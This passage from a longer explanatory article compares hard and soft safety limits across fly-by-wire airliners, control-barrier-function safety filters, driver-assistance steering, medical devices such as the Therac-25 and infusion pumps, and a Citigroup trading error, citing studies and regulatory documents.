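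On the 777, the faster pull reduced the height loss by 20 feet with flaps up. In landing configuration it increased the loss by 17 feet, although the simulator had predicted an improvement. Even then, the aircraft spent less time below its starting height and ended up higher than with the slower pull.

These are single runs at different weights and, with flaps up, different speeds, so they don't show which aircraft escapes better. The association itself found no distinct advantage for soft limits in raw performance.

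The two aircraft clearly differed in how reliably pilots could reach that performance. Neither cockpit displayed pitch rate, and the evaluators found 3 degrees per second so hard to judge that they called it impractical for airline crews. Hard pulls in the 777 often took the nose 2 or 3 degrees past the target. In one run the nose rose to 30 degrees and the stall warning went off. The aircraft slowed to 105 knots and stopped climbing after gaining 900 feet, with its engines at full thrust. In the A330 the pilot only had to hold the stick against its stop, which took no special training. Familiarity with the A320 may have helped, but it seems unlikely to account for much of the difference because the technique is so simple.

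In 1995 an American Airlines flight with conventional controls hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, while its crew was trying to climb away. The association quoted the investigators' estimate that the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had held the best angle of attack perfectly. It thought fly-by-wire might have made a difference.

United Airlines changed its escape procedure for Airbus aircraft after the tests, but the evaluators still preferred the 777's soft limits. They called this a subjective judgement, reasoning that a pilot might need the aircraft's full capability in a situation the designers had not foreseen.

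The union had a stake in the question because it was partly evaluating its own members' authority in the cockpit, and it argued elsewhere in the same document that nothing must limit that authority. That is some reason to discount its preference, but the measurements are more credible because they favoured the design the union liked less.

The tests could not settle the union's objection in any case, because it concerns performance outside the limits, and the tests measured how easily a pilot can get the performance inside them. The highest load in the table is 2.25 g, so no pilot reached the 2.5 g at which an Airbus would have prevented a harder pull.

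### When a pilot might need more than 2.5 g

The association's main example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine on February 19, 1985, while cruising northwest of San Francisco. The autopilot could not keep the wings level as the aircraft slowed, and the plane rolled over and dived. The pilots pulled out of the dive at well over 2.5 g, which damaged the tail, and landed safely. The association argues that a hard limit would have prevented them from pulling so hard.

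The benefit of a harder pull is easy to estimate. If an aircraft dives at angle γ and speed V, and its speed stays constant during a pull-out at load factor n, then:

altitude lost = (V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

US rules require an airliner's structure to withstand half as much again as its 2.5 g design limit, or 3.75 g, before it fails. At 350 knots, the formula gives these losses:

| Dive angle | Pull-out at 2.5 g | Pull-out at 3.75 g |
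|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 930 ft | 520 ft |
| 60 degrees | 3,100 ft | 1,800 ft |

A pilot pulling out of the steeper dive from 2,500 feet above the ground would hit the ground at 2.5 g but clear it at 3.75 g. As the association says, hitting terrain does more damage to an aircraft than excessive load. The association also calculated that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g, but conceded that no engineering analysis supported this.

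Flight 006 is nevertheless weak evidence against hard limits, because a protected aircraft would probably not have entered the dive. In its normal mode, an A330 limits bank to 67 degrees and keeps its angle of attack below the stall. Those limits might have failed if the uneven thrust had overpowered the control surfaces, but the 747 had no such protection. A gentler pull, without the extra load, might also have been enough, since the pilots levelled out thousands of feet above the ocean.

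Hard limits can also reduce height loss by removing hesitation. The association notes that airliners usually have no instrument showing load factor, and that fear of overstressing the aircraft can delay a pilot's recovery. In the 60-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 510 feet every second, so a pilot who hesitates for two and a half seconds loses all the height that pulling 3.75 g instead of 2.5 g would save.

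The F-16 fighter, which had hard limits from the start, is a better example for the union's side. Its designers did not predict that it could settle into a deep stall, a stable condition in which the wing stays stalled. The limits left pilots without enough control to recover, and their last option was to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override. Fighters go to extremes that airliners avoid, but the F-16 shows that a limit can trap an aircraft in a state its designers did not foresee. Airbus also misjudged an extreme when it assumed, on the older A300, that no aircraft would ever roll faster than 40 degrees per second. It used that rate to trigger a self-test of the cockpit displays, so the crew of one A300 temporarily lost all their displays during an upset.

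The case for exceeding 2.5 g therefore depends on aircraft that end up outside the envelope despite the protection, perhaps because of violent turbulence or a failure. The association proposed a button that would remove the hard limits in these cases. Pilots could simply pull fully back in ordinary emergencies, as in the A330, and use the button to get the 777's extra capability in others. Like an emergency release on an interlock, the button would help only pilots who recognised in time that the limit was the problem.

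### What regulators require

When an airliner model has a new feature that the general rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A commenter on the draft conditions for the A320 asked the agency to require a pilot override, citing studies in which pilots wanted one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the aircraft, issued in December 1988, did not require one. The agency considered the limits broad enough for safe manoeuvring and noted that some of them stopped applying after certain failures. It also required that the protections not hinder recovery if the aircraft was thrown outside its envelope. That requirement directly addresses the union's worry, although meeting it depends on the manufacturer foreseeing how the aircraft might leave its envelope.

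In its *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Embraer EMB-550, a business jet with hard load limits, the FAA acknowledged that some pilots had come to rely on being able to exceed the design load limit in extreme emergencies, such as recovering from an upset or avoiding a collision. It still found "no regulatory or safety reason to prohibit" a load limiter, and thought that pilots who knew the structure was safe might feel freer to use the full range of the stick.

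The FAA's conditions mainly prevent the limit from being too tight. The limiter must allow at least 2.5 g with flaps up and 2 g with flaps extended, which are also the A330's values. The FAA set no maximum for the limit and did not require a limiter. If a manufacturer sets the limit beyond the structure's design load, the stick should have a very obvious feel that discourages the pilot from accidentally overstressing the aircraft. In effect, the agency accepts either a hard limit at the design load or a strong warning there that the pilot can pull past.

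Airbus, Boeing, regulators and the pilots' association later worked together on permanent rules. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) uses "protection" for any function that affects a pilot's ability to reach the edge of the flight envelope, and "limiting" for one the pilot cannot override. The group considered whether pilots should always be able to override such functions, but decided that a single rule was impractical and that it would decide the question separately for each function.

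Eight of the 14 dissenting opinions on envelope protection concerned how to specify the permitted failure rate of a limiter. Canada's regulator wanted the rules to set a maximum of one failure per 100,000 flight hours, because the software was replacing the aircraft's natural stability. Airbus thought the general rules on system failures were enough. Both sides assumed there would be hard limits, but disagreed about what happens to a pilot who has learned to rely on a limit if that limit fails.

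The FAA was still writing conditions for individual models several years later. In 2022 the US Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* covered a full-time load limiter on the French-built Dassault Falcon 6X. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Gulfstream G700 and G800, two American business jets, borrow wording from the advisory group and describe an angle-of-attack limit that "cannot be overridden by the flightcrew". Since these aircraft cannot stall while the system works, the FAA does not require a stall warning in normal operation, but it does require one after any limiter failure that the manufacturer cannot show to be extremely improbable. Hard limits are now common on both sides of the Atlantic, which makes the slogan about Airbus and Boeing even less accurate.

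### Accident rates

If protection prevents accidents, aircraft with it should stall less often. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. If fly-by-wire aircraft had made only a tenth of the flights and been as likely to stall as the others, there would have been about a 6 percent chance that none of the 27 accidents involved one. Soon after the count ended, two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled when faulty sensors had impaired their protection.

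Airbus, which sells aircraft with envelope protection, reported in 2023 that accidents involving loss of control in flight had fallen by 89 percent for the latest generations of airliners with the feature. Some of the improvement would probably have come without any limits on the pilot's commands, because newer aircraft also have better displays, warnings and engines, and the airlines that can afford them may train their crews better.

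Neither set of figures helps to choose between hard and soft limits. Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the protected aircraft. It also includes Embraer's E-Jets, whose controls Niedermeier and Lambregts describe as a much simpler kind of fly-by-wire with little or no added stability. In the count of stall accidents, neither Airbus nor Boeing fly-by-wire aircraft had any. Such accidents are now so rare that even a real difference between the two designs could take decades to show.

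Shared software also creates a risk that may not show up in accident rates until something goes wrong. A flaw in flight-control software can be present in thousands of aircraft at once, whereas a pilot's error endangers only one. In November 2025 Airbus ordered urgent changes to about 6,000 A320-family jets, roughly half the fleet, after a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost altitude. According to TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw*, the company had found a vulnerability to solar flares, although it was unproven that flares had caused the incident. For most of the aircraft, the fix was to reload an earlier version of the software that handles the nose angle. Boeing's design does not avoid this risk, since soft limits also run on flight computers, but a 777 crew that suspects a fault in the computers can turn them off with an overhead switch.

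## Computing the smallest correction to an operator's command

Whether a command is dangerous often depends on what is nearby. A remotely driven vehicle can safely drive at 6 metres per second across an empty yard, but not when it is 3 metres from a wall. An airliner's hard limits are the same over the ocean as in front of a mountain, but a safety filter is an algorithm that recalculates the limit many times a second from the system's current state. If the operator's command is safe, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest safe command.

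### The safety margin

The designer starts with a safety margin, written h(x), where x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed. The margin is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. If the vehicle must stay 2 metres from the wall and d is its distance in metres, then:

h = d − 2

A rule that only required h to stay positive could act too late, because the vehicle might reach the 2-metre line at full speed. The control barrier condition therefore limits how fast the margin may shrink:

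rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The designer chooses a positive number α. If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, h is called a control barrier function. A vehicle driving towards the wall at speed u loses u metres of margin every second, so with α at 0.5 per second the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5h.

At 10 metres from the wall, the margin is 8 metres and the speed limit is 4 m/s. If the operator asks for 6 m/s, the filter chooses the speed u that minimises (u − 6)² without exceeding the limit, which gives 4 m/s.

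| Distance from wall | Margin h | Highest permitted speed | Result of a 6 m/s command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 18 m | 9 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 14 m | 12 m | 6 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 10 m | 8 m | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

If the operator keeps asking for 6 m/s, the remaining margin halves about every 1.4 seconds, and the vehicle creeps towards the line without crossing it.

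When the operator also steers, the closest safe command may be a slight turn. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind. They wrote it as a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve while the vehicle is moving.

α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 0.5, it starts to slow a 6 m/s vehicle 14 metres from the wall, and at 2, it starts at 5 metres. Raising α requires harder braking, but lowering it blocks speeds that a good driver could have handled. Zhang and Tron (2026) point out in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* that an operator may want earlier and stronger intervention near pedestrians than near fixed obstacles. Their system learns the settings from a recorded drive in which the operator marks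 how strongly it should have reacted.

Making the smallest correction at each instant can still lead to a poor result. Suppose an autopilot steers straight for a goal behind a pillar. The filter may cancel the forward motion, so the vehicle avoids the pillar but stays stopped in front of it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes how filters can create such unwanted resting points, some of which the system returns to after a small disturbance. A human driver who can see the pillar will probably steer around it.

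### From no limit to a hard limit

The limit so far is hard. To soften it, the designer lets the filter exceed it by an amount δ, at a cost set by a penalty p. At 10 metres from the wall, the filter now has to:

minimise (u − 6)² + p × δ², with u ≤ 4 + δ

The filter will not use more of δ than it needs, so δ equals u − 4. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

u = (6 + 4p) ÷ (1 + p)

| Penalty p | Resulting speed |
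|---|---|
| 0 | 6 m/s |
| 1 | 5 m/s |
| 3 | 4.5 m/s |
| 9 | 4.2 m/s |
| 99 | 4.02 m/s |

If violating the restriction carries no penalty, the restriction has no effect. Raising the penalty makes it stricter, until it is in practice a hard limit. Hard and soft limits therefore differ in degree, and the designer chooses how strict the limit is by setting the penalty.

As on the Boeing 777, a persistent operator can get past any soft limit. With p at 3, if the operator holds the command at 6 m/s, the vehicle crosses the 2-metre line at 1.5 m/s and hits the wall at 0.75 m/s. With p at 12, the vehicle settles 1 metre from the wall under the same command, but it would still hit the wall if the operator commanded more than 12 m/s.

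Some designers soften the limit for a reason unrelated to the operator's authority. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) note in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* that filters often include a term that softens the limit so that the calculation always has an answer. A limit that appears strict may therefore be exceeded when the constraints conflict.

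Zhang and Tron's filter pushes back on the operator's hand instead of changing the command. The force is proportional to the gap between the operator's command and the safe one. In the wall example, the joystick would push back in proportion to the 2 m/s gap, while the vehicle continued at 6 m/s. The motors would receive the same command as with p = 0, but the operator would get a warning that an unfiltered vehicle would not give.

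### What the guarantee assumes

A hard limit mathematically guarantees that a vehicle starting on the safe side of the line stays there. For a real vehicle, this guarantee holds only if its sensors and model are correct and its actuators are strong enough.

Suppose the sensor reads 3 metres when the wall is 10 metres away. The filter calculates a margin of 1 metre and allows 0.5 m/s. An operator who asks for 4 m/s, which is safe, gets only an eighth of that speed, so the filter has made a false block. A soft limit reduces the harm: with p at 3, it would allow about 1.9 m/s if the operator asked for 6 m/s. The opposite error is worse, because if the sensor reads 10 metres when the wall is 3 metres away, the hard limit allows 4 m/s, and at that speed the vehicle hits the wall in three-quarters of a second unless the reading corrects itself.

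The filter relies on its model to predict what each command will do. Suppose the ground slopes, so that the vehicle rolls towards the wall 0.5 m/s faster than commanded. If the model leaves this out, the vehicle ends up 1 metre from the wall, on the wrong side of the line. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues studied how the method behaves when the model is slightly wrong in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). Chaubey and colleagues instead design for the worst disturbance within stated bounds. That protects the vehicle as long as the bounds are right, but it makes the filter reject more commands on level ground.

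The wall example also assumed that the vehicle changes speed instantly. At 42 metres from the wall, the rule allows 20 m/s. If the brakes can slow the vehicle by only 3 m/s every second, it needs 67 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter commands. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict, in which no command satisfies both the safety condition and the actuator's limits. For one class of systems, it gives tests that show in advance where such a command exists. Chaubey and colleagues calculate beforehand the set of states from which the available commands can always keep the system safe, and they keep the system within that set. With these brakes, the vehicle could travel at no more than about 15.5 m/s at 42 metres and still stop at the line.

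### Steering that resists and steering that refuses

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba have compared hard and soft protection in driving simulators. Their systems used fixed triggers instead of barrier functions, but the choice between hard and soft restriction is the same. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) tested three kinds of help for drivers about to change lanes into a car in their blind spot: an audible alert, a steering wheel that became heavier, and steering that cancelled the driver's input. Cancelling the input prevented collisions better than the heavier wheel did, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two.

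Inagaki nevertheless came to favour soft protection, the heavier wheel, for lane changes. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (Inagaki, 2018), an essay in Japanese, describes a hypothetical case in which a petrol tanker brakes so suddenly that the car behind cannot stop in time. The driver swerves, but a car is approaching in the next lane, so hard protection holds the wheels straight and the car hits the tanker. The machine cannot detect whether the driver has overlooked the approaching car or has decided that swerving is the only way to avoid the tanker. Inagaki would keep hard protection for slips that a machine can detect, such as stamping on the accelerator instead of the brake in a car park, and accepts that some mistaken lane changes will end in crashes under soft protection.

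*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) describes an experiment that included a situation similar to the tanker's. Of 48 drivers, half had a wheel that stiffened from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres and half had automatic steering that ignored their input. In some runs the danger was a car in the blind spot, which both systems could detect, and in others it was something neither could detect, such as a fast car approaching from behind. In the hardest scenario, a motorbike in the blind spot triggered the system, and then the car ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone was almost never enough, so the driver had to steer.

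| Crashes in 48 hazardous lane changes | Heavier wheel | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable danger, side crashes | 6 | 0 |
| Detectable danger, rear-end crashes | 1 | 3 |
| Undetectable danger, side crashes | 23 | 20 |
| Undetectable danger, rear-end crashes | 9 | 20 |

In total, automatic steering had 3 crashes and the heavier wheel had 7 when the sensors could detect the danger, compared with 40 and 32 when they could not. At those rates, automatic steering would have fewer crashes overall if the sensors missed the danger in fewer than about a third of hazardous lane changes. That fraction is only a rough guide because the counts are small and the dangers were staged. Drivers also accepted automatic steering more readily for the detectable dangers and the heavier wheel more readily for the others.

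Better sensors strengthened the case for hard protection. Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* describes a second experiment from the same project, in which the systems could detect vehicles over a wider area. Forty drivers, in four groups of 10, each faced four hazardous lane changes. Drivers without help crashed in 27 of 40 lane changes, those with the heavier wheel in 10, and those with automatic steering in none. The fourth group's system cancelled the driver's steering only when the other car was in the blind spot, and stiffened the wheel when the driver could have seen the danger. This group crashed five times, yet trusted its system more than the automatic steering group trusted theirs.

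Drivers also crashed less with practice. In a third experiment, 42 drivers crashed in 77 of 168 hazardous lane changes without help and in 26 on their first day with the mixed system. After training they crashed in 8, and a week later in none. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) concludes that good design is not enough unless drivers understand the system. But the drivers met the same four kinds of danger each time, and no comparison group practised without the system, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what to expect.

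### Limits that pilots can feel

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to let pilots feel an Airbus-style protection system through the sidestick. The feedback left the limits unchanged, so their experiments do not compare hard limits with soft ones. In an early test by Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015), participants liked the feedback and could tell which limit was acting, but did not consistently notice changes in the aircraft's condition.

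*Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) reports on three later designs, all tested in simulators. The first combined a tick felt in the stick at the edge of the safe range with shaking, growing stiffness and a shifting neutral position. Eleven Airbus pilots flew approaches with windshear or ice on the wings. They said the feedback made them more aware of the situation, but it made no significant difference to their performance, safety margins or workload.

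The second design used only vibrations, shaped to let the pilot feel which way to move the stick. Twenty-four private pilots flew a demanding course with windshear, and again the feedback made no significant difference. They seemed to learn faster with it, though the effect was not statistically significant.

In the third design, the stick stiffened and moved towards the position that would take the aircraft away from the limit. On their first encounter with windshear, pilots with this guidance lost an average of 316 metres of height, compared with 394 for pilots without feedback and 400 for those with vibrations. They also kept significantly closer to the safe angle of attack than the vibration group, but their advantage over pilots without feedback was not significant. The pilots without feedback caught up after a few runs. When the researchers switched the guidance off, the performance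 of those who had relied on it got worse. This is a serious drawback if a sensor fault can disable the limit and the guidance at the same time.

### Many small corrections or a few large ones

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent filter studies, tested 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove with a filter that made the smallest correction needed to satisfy a barrier condition. A second group had a filter that did nothing until the last moment at which it could still save the car, then took over completely. A third group drove unassisted. Drivers could not override either filter.

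The smallest-correction filter acted more often than the last-moment filter (30.3 percent of the time versus 19.7 percent) but changed the driver's input less (by 0.18 on average versus 0.31, on controls scaled from −1 to 1). Drivers using it felt more in control than those using the last-moment filter, and about as much in control as unaided drivers. They also left the track significantly less often than unaided drivers, but did not have significantly fewer collisions with the other car. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

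A hard limit therefore need not feel like a loss of control if it acts early and gently. The filter's safety guarantee depends on a margin that a neural network learned over three weeks of training in the simulator. Oh and colleagues did not try to prove that this margin was valid, so the result does not prove mathematically that the filter was safe. They also warn that drivers who use the filter for a long time may come to rely on it.

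Other studies only partly agree on how operators respond to being corrected. Chaubey and colleagues tested their filter on 66 people in a simulation and found lower workload, more trust, a stronger sense of control and better performance. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that people operating a robot arm split into those who preferred the filtered assistance and those who wanted no assistance.

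*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that blends the operator's commands with its own, giving the operator's commands more weight when the operator moves the joystick. People rated full manual control slightly easier, but 9 out of 10 would have chosen the shared version for an eight-hour day. None of the 50 trials ended in a collision, with or without the assistance, so the experiment could not show whether the assistance prevents collisions.

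## Warnings, confirmations and delays that an operator can pass

A safety filter changes a command that it calculates to be unsafe. Simpler devices leave the command unchanged but make the operator press another button, phone a colleague or wait before it takes effect. Unlike an interlock, these devices eventually let a correct command through, but they stop a wrong one only if the extra step leads somebody to notice the error.

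### What each device catches

A warning flags something unusual about a command, and a confirmation prompt requires the operator to confirm the command before it runs. Second-person approval holds the command until a colleague agrees. A rate limit makes a large command take effect gradually, so that people have time to stop it.

An arm-and-execute control requires two separate commands for one action. The first arms the system, which prepares the action without starting it, and the second executes it. Between the two, the display can show what is armed, and the operator can cancel. If the second command does not come within a set time, the system usually disarms itself. Ground controllers often protect hazardous spacecraft commands this way.

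| Device | Error it catches best | How repetition weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A wrong value that the operator would recognise on a second look | Operators stop reading it |
| Confirmation prompt | A slip, if the prompt restates the command | Answering "yes" becomes part of giving the command |
| Arm-and-execute | A single stray press or knock | The two movements merge into one habit |
| Second-person approval | A mistake that the first person believes in | The approver learns to trust the first person and stops checking |
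| Rate limit or delay | An error that people notice only from its effects | Staff loosen the limit or stop watching |

Arming has to be harmless in itself, but on SpaceShipTwo, unlocking the feather early in the climb was dangerous. The movements for arming and activating should also differ, because an operator can easily run two presses of the same button together.

### Why repeated warnings stop working

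Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. It is partly a reasonable adjustment to the odds. Suppose a warning appears on 9 out of 10 wrong commands and 1 out of 100 correct ones. If p is the fraction of commands that are wrong, then:

justified share of warnings = 0.9p ÷ [0.9p + 0.01 × (1 − p)]

An "are you sure?" prompt that follows every command is justified only in the fraction p.

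| Wrong commands | Justified warnings | Justified prompts, if every command brings one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |

If operators make one error in 10,000 commands, and the system flags that error along with 99 correct commands, they can dismiss every warning unread and be right 99 times in 100. The fewer errors operators make, the more likely a given warning is to be a false alarm.

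Most of the evidence on habituation comes from hospitals, because their computers log every alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts make overriding automatic, so clinicians also miss the true ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites research in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts also reported a greater loss of vigilance. They may have had sicker patients or less time, so the comparison does not prove that the alerts caused the difference.

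### A pause that came after the harm

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or an electron beam. Leveson reports in *Medical Devices* that it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. An older model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware circuits that kept the electron beam off if its settings were wrong. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection.

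After a minor fault, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing P, up to five times before a full reset was required. *The Operator Interface*, a companion to the main published investigation, describes error messages that were often just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. On some days one clinic had about 40 malfunctions from low dose rates. An operator testified that she had become insensitive to the stops, and that her instructors had left her believing an overdose was virtually impossible.

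*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident in Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She corrected it and pressed return to skip through the other entries. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam. But she had edited so quickly that a software error left the machine with a mixture of settings for the two modes.

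The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. The operator pressed P, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam fired again. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later.

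Three weeks after that treatment, the same operator made and corrected the same slip with another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she ran to him instead of pressing P, but the single burst killed him. A clearer message might have spared the first patient the second burst, but it could not have prevented the first burst, which lasted less than a second. Leveson and Turner therefore call the interface "really a side issue" and consider the decision to depend on software for safety more important. The Therac-20 contained the same software error. When students at the University of Chicago triggered it, sometimes three times in a week, the machine blew fuses and the beam stayed off.

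The display would have misled even an operator who read it carefully, because it showed too small a dose. Moses and Shamo (2013), who use the Therac-25 as their case study in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, call an operator's knowledge adequate only if the operator can always tell when the system is misbehaving. At Tyler, nothing on the screen distinguished a massive overdose from one of the day's routine stops.

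The machine's operators set some values by hand beside the patient and originally had to retype them at the console so that the computer could compare the two. When operators complained that this took too long, the manufacturer let them copy values by pressing return. A copied value always matches the original, so the comparison could no longer catch mistakes in those values.

### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

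An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Newer pumps store a library of drugs, many with both a soft and a hard limit on the dose. To exceed the hard limit, the nurse has to leave the library and run the pump in basic mode, without the limits.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who work for the pump maker Baxter, report the largest recent count in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*. They analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9 percent of soft-limit alerts and 97.8 percent of alerts about a large change in rate. They changed the infusion in response to about one in 28 of the 3.8 million alerts they could override.

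An override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. A high override rate therefore does not show that staff are careless. Souza and colleagues had no data on whether the overrides were right. The best evidence on that question concerns alerts to people prescribing drugs, not to nurses programming pumps. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts judged 29 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate. For dose alerts, the range was 44 to 89 percent. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, in which nearly all the overrides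 were appropriate. The researchers identified seven cases of harm, and harm was more likely when the override was inappropriate.

Hard limits stop some very large errors. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied an American intensive care unit for newborns. Nurses there overrode 79 percent of alerts about doses above the soft maximum. The hard maximum blocked 160 attempts, some at many times the permitted dose and one at 29 times. The researchers examined 20 of the blocks and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five may have been attempts to fill the pump's tubing quickly, which would make them false blocks. In one month, a single patient accounted for three-quarters of all the alerts. Once a nurse has decided that an unusual dose suits a patient, further alerts about the same dose give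 no new information.

*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hospital in Bogotá recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks in 2023. In one case, a nurse entered 200 milligrams an hour of the sedative midazolam, when the limit was 15. The study treats the blocks as prevented errors, but midazolam alone produced 735 of them in 591 infusions, which suggests repeated attempts or a limit too tight for some patients, as well as slips.

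Nurses in Bogotá ran 34 percent of infusions in basic mode, which has no limits, compared with 13 percent in the newborn unit and 4 percent in the Baxter data. Melton and colleagues traced some of this use to a library that lacked many of the fluids nurses needed. Hard limits that block too much ordinary work, or a library that omits it, can therefore lead staff to use basic mode instead.

Adjusting the limits reduces the number of alerts but may not make people heed the rest. *Optimizing IV smart pump software to reduce alerts* (Johnston, 2026) describes a hospital project in which mean alerts fell by nearly half, from 4.87 to 2.57, and mean overrides fell from 3.35 to 1.94. Staff were interrupted less often, but they overrode 75 percent of alerts, up from 69 percent.

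### A nearly hard stop for a dangerous pair of drugs

Alerts do some good despite the override rates. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested whether a stronger alert would do more.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to an intervention group or a control group. If someone in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, the computer blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the prescriber could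 get past the block by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. The control group had the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk.

Prescribers gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within 10 minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 percent). However, two patients in the intervention group received warfarin late and two received the antibiotic late. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* puts the longest delay at three days. The university's ethics board stopped the trial early, although Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block so obviously beneficial that withholding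 it from the control group would be unethical.

At the control group's rate, 26 of the 194 alerts would have brought the desired response, so the block changed about 85 more orders, or roughly 21 for each known delay. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the study counted orders, not bleeding. It could also have counted a false block as a success if a prescriber gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

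A similar obstacle worked well for laboratory tests, where delay is less risky than it is for urgent drugs. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a hospital that made doctors phone the laboratory before they could repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors called to override only 3 percent of the blocks, and the hospital saved $183,586 in two years, not counting the doctors' time.

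### 711 warnings and one button

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for their value, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

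A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed a total of −58,000,000. The trader checked the total and saw the expected number. A box then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The warning about the order's total size gave no figure because the price was missing. The trader clicked a button that overrode all the soft warnings at once.

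Hard limits on individual shares removed $248 billion of the order. A final prompt displayed the remaining $196 billion or so, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". Habituation may have contributed, but the mistake is easy to explain without it, because the warning box let people dismiss hundreds of unread warnings with one click.

Delay limited the damage far more than the prompts did. Further blocks left $189 billion of the order, which went to an algorithm that divided it into small pieces to sell over the day. Automatic controls suspended most of the individual share orders as they ran. About ten minutes later, the trader noticed a strange figure on a risk display, found the error and cancelled the order. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1 percent of what had reached the algorithm, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares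 briefly fell by 4 percent.

Colleagues who should have caught the error did not. The staff monitoring the algorithm that morning were covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team emailed them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

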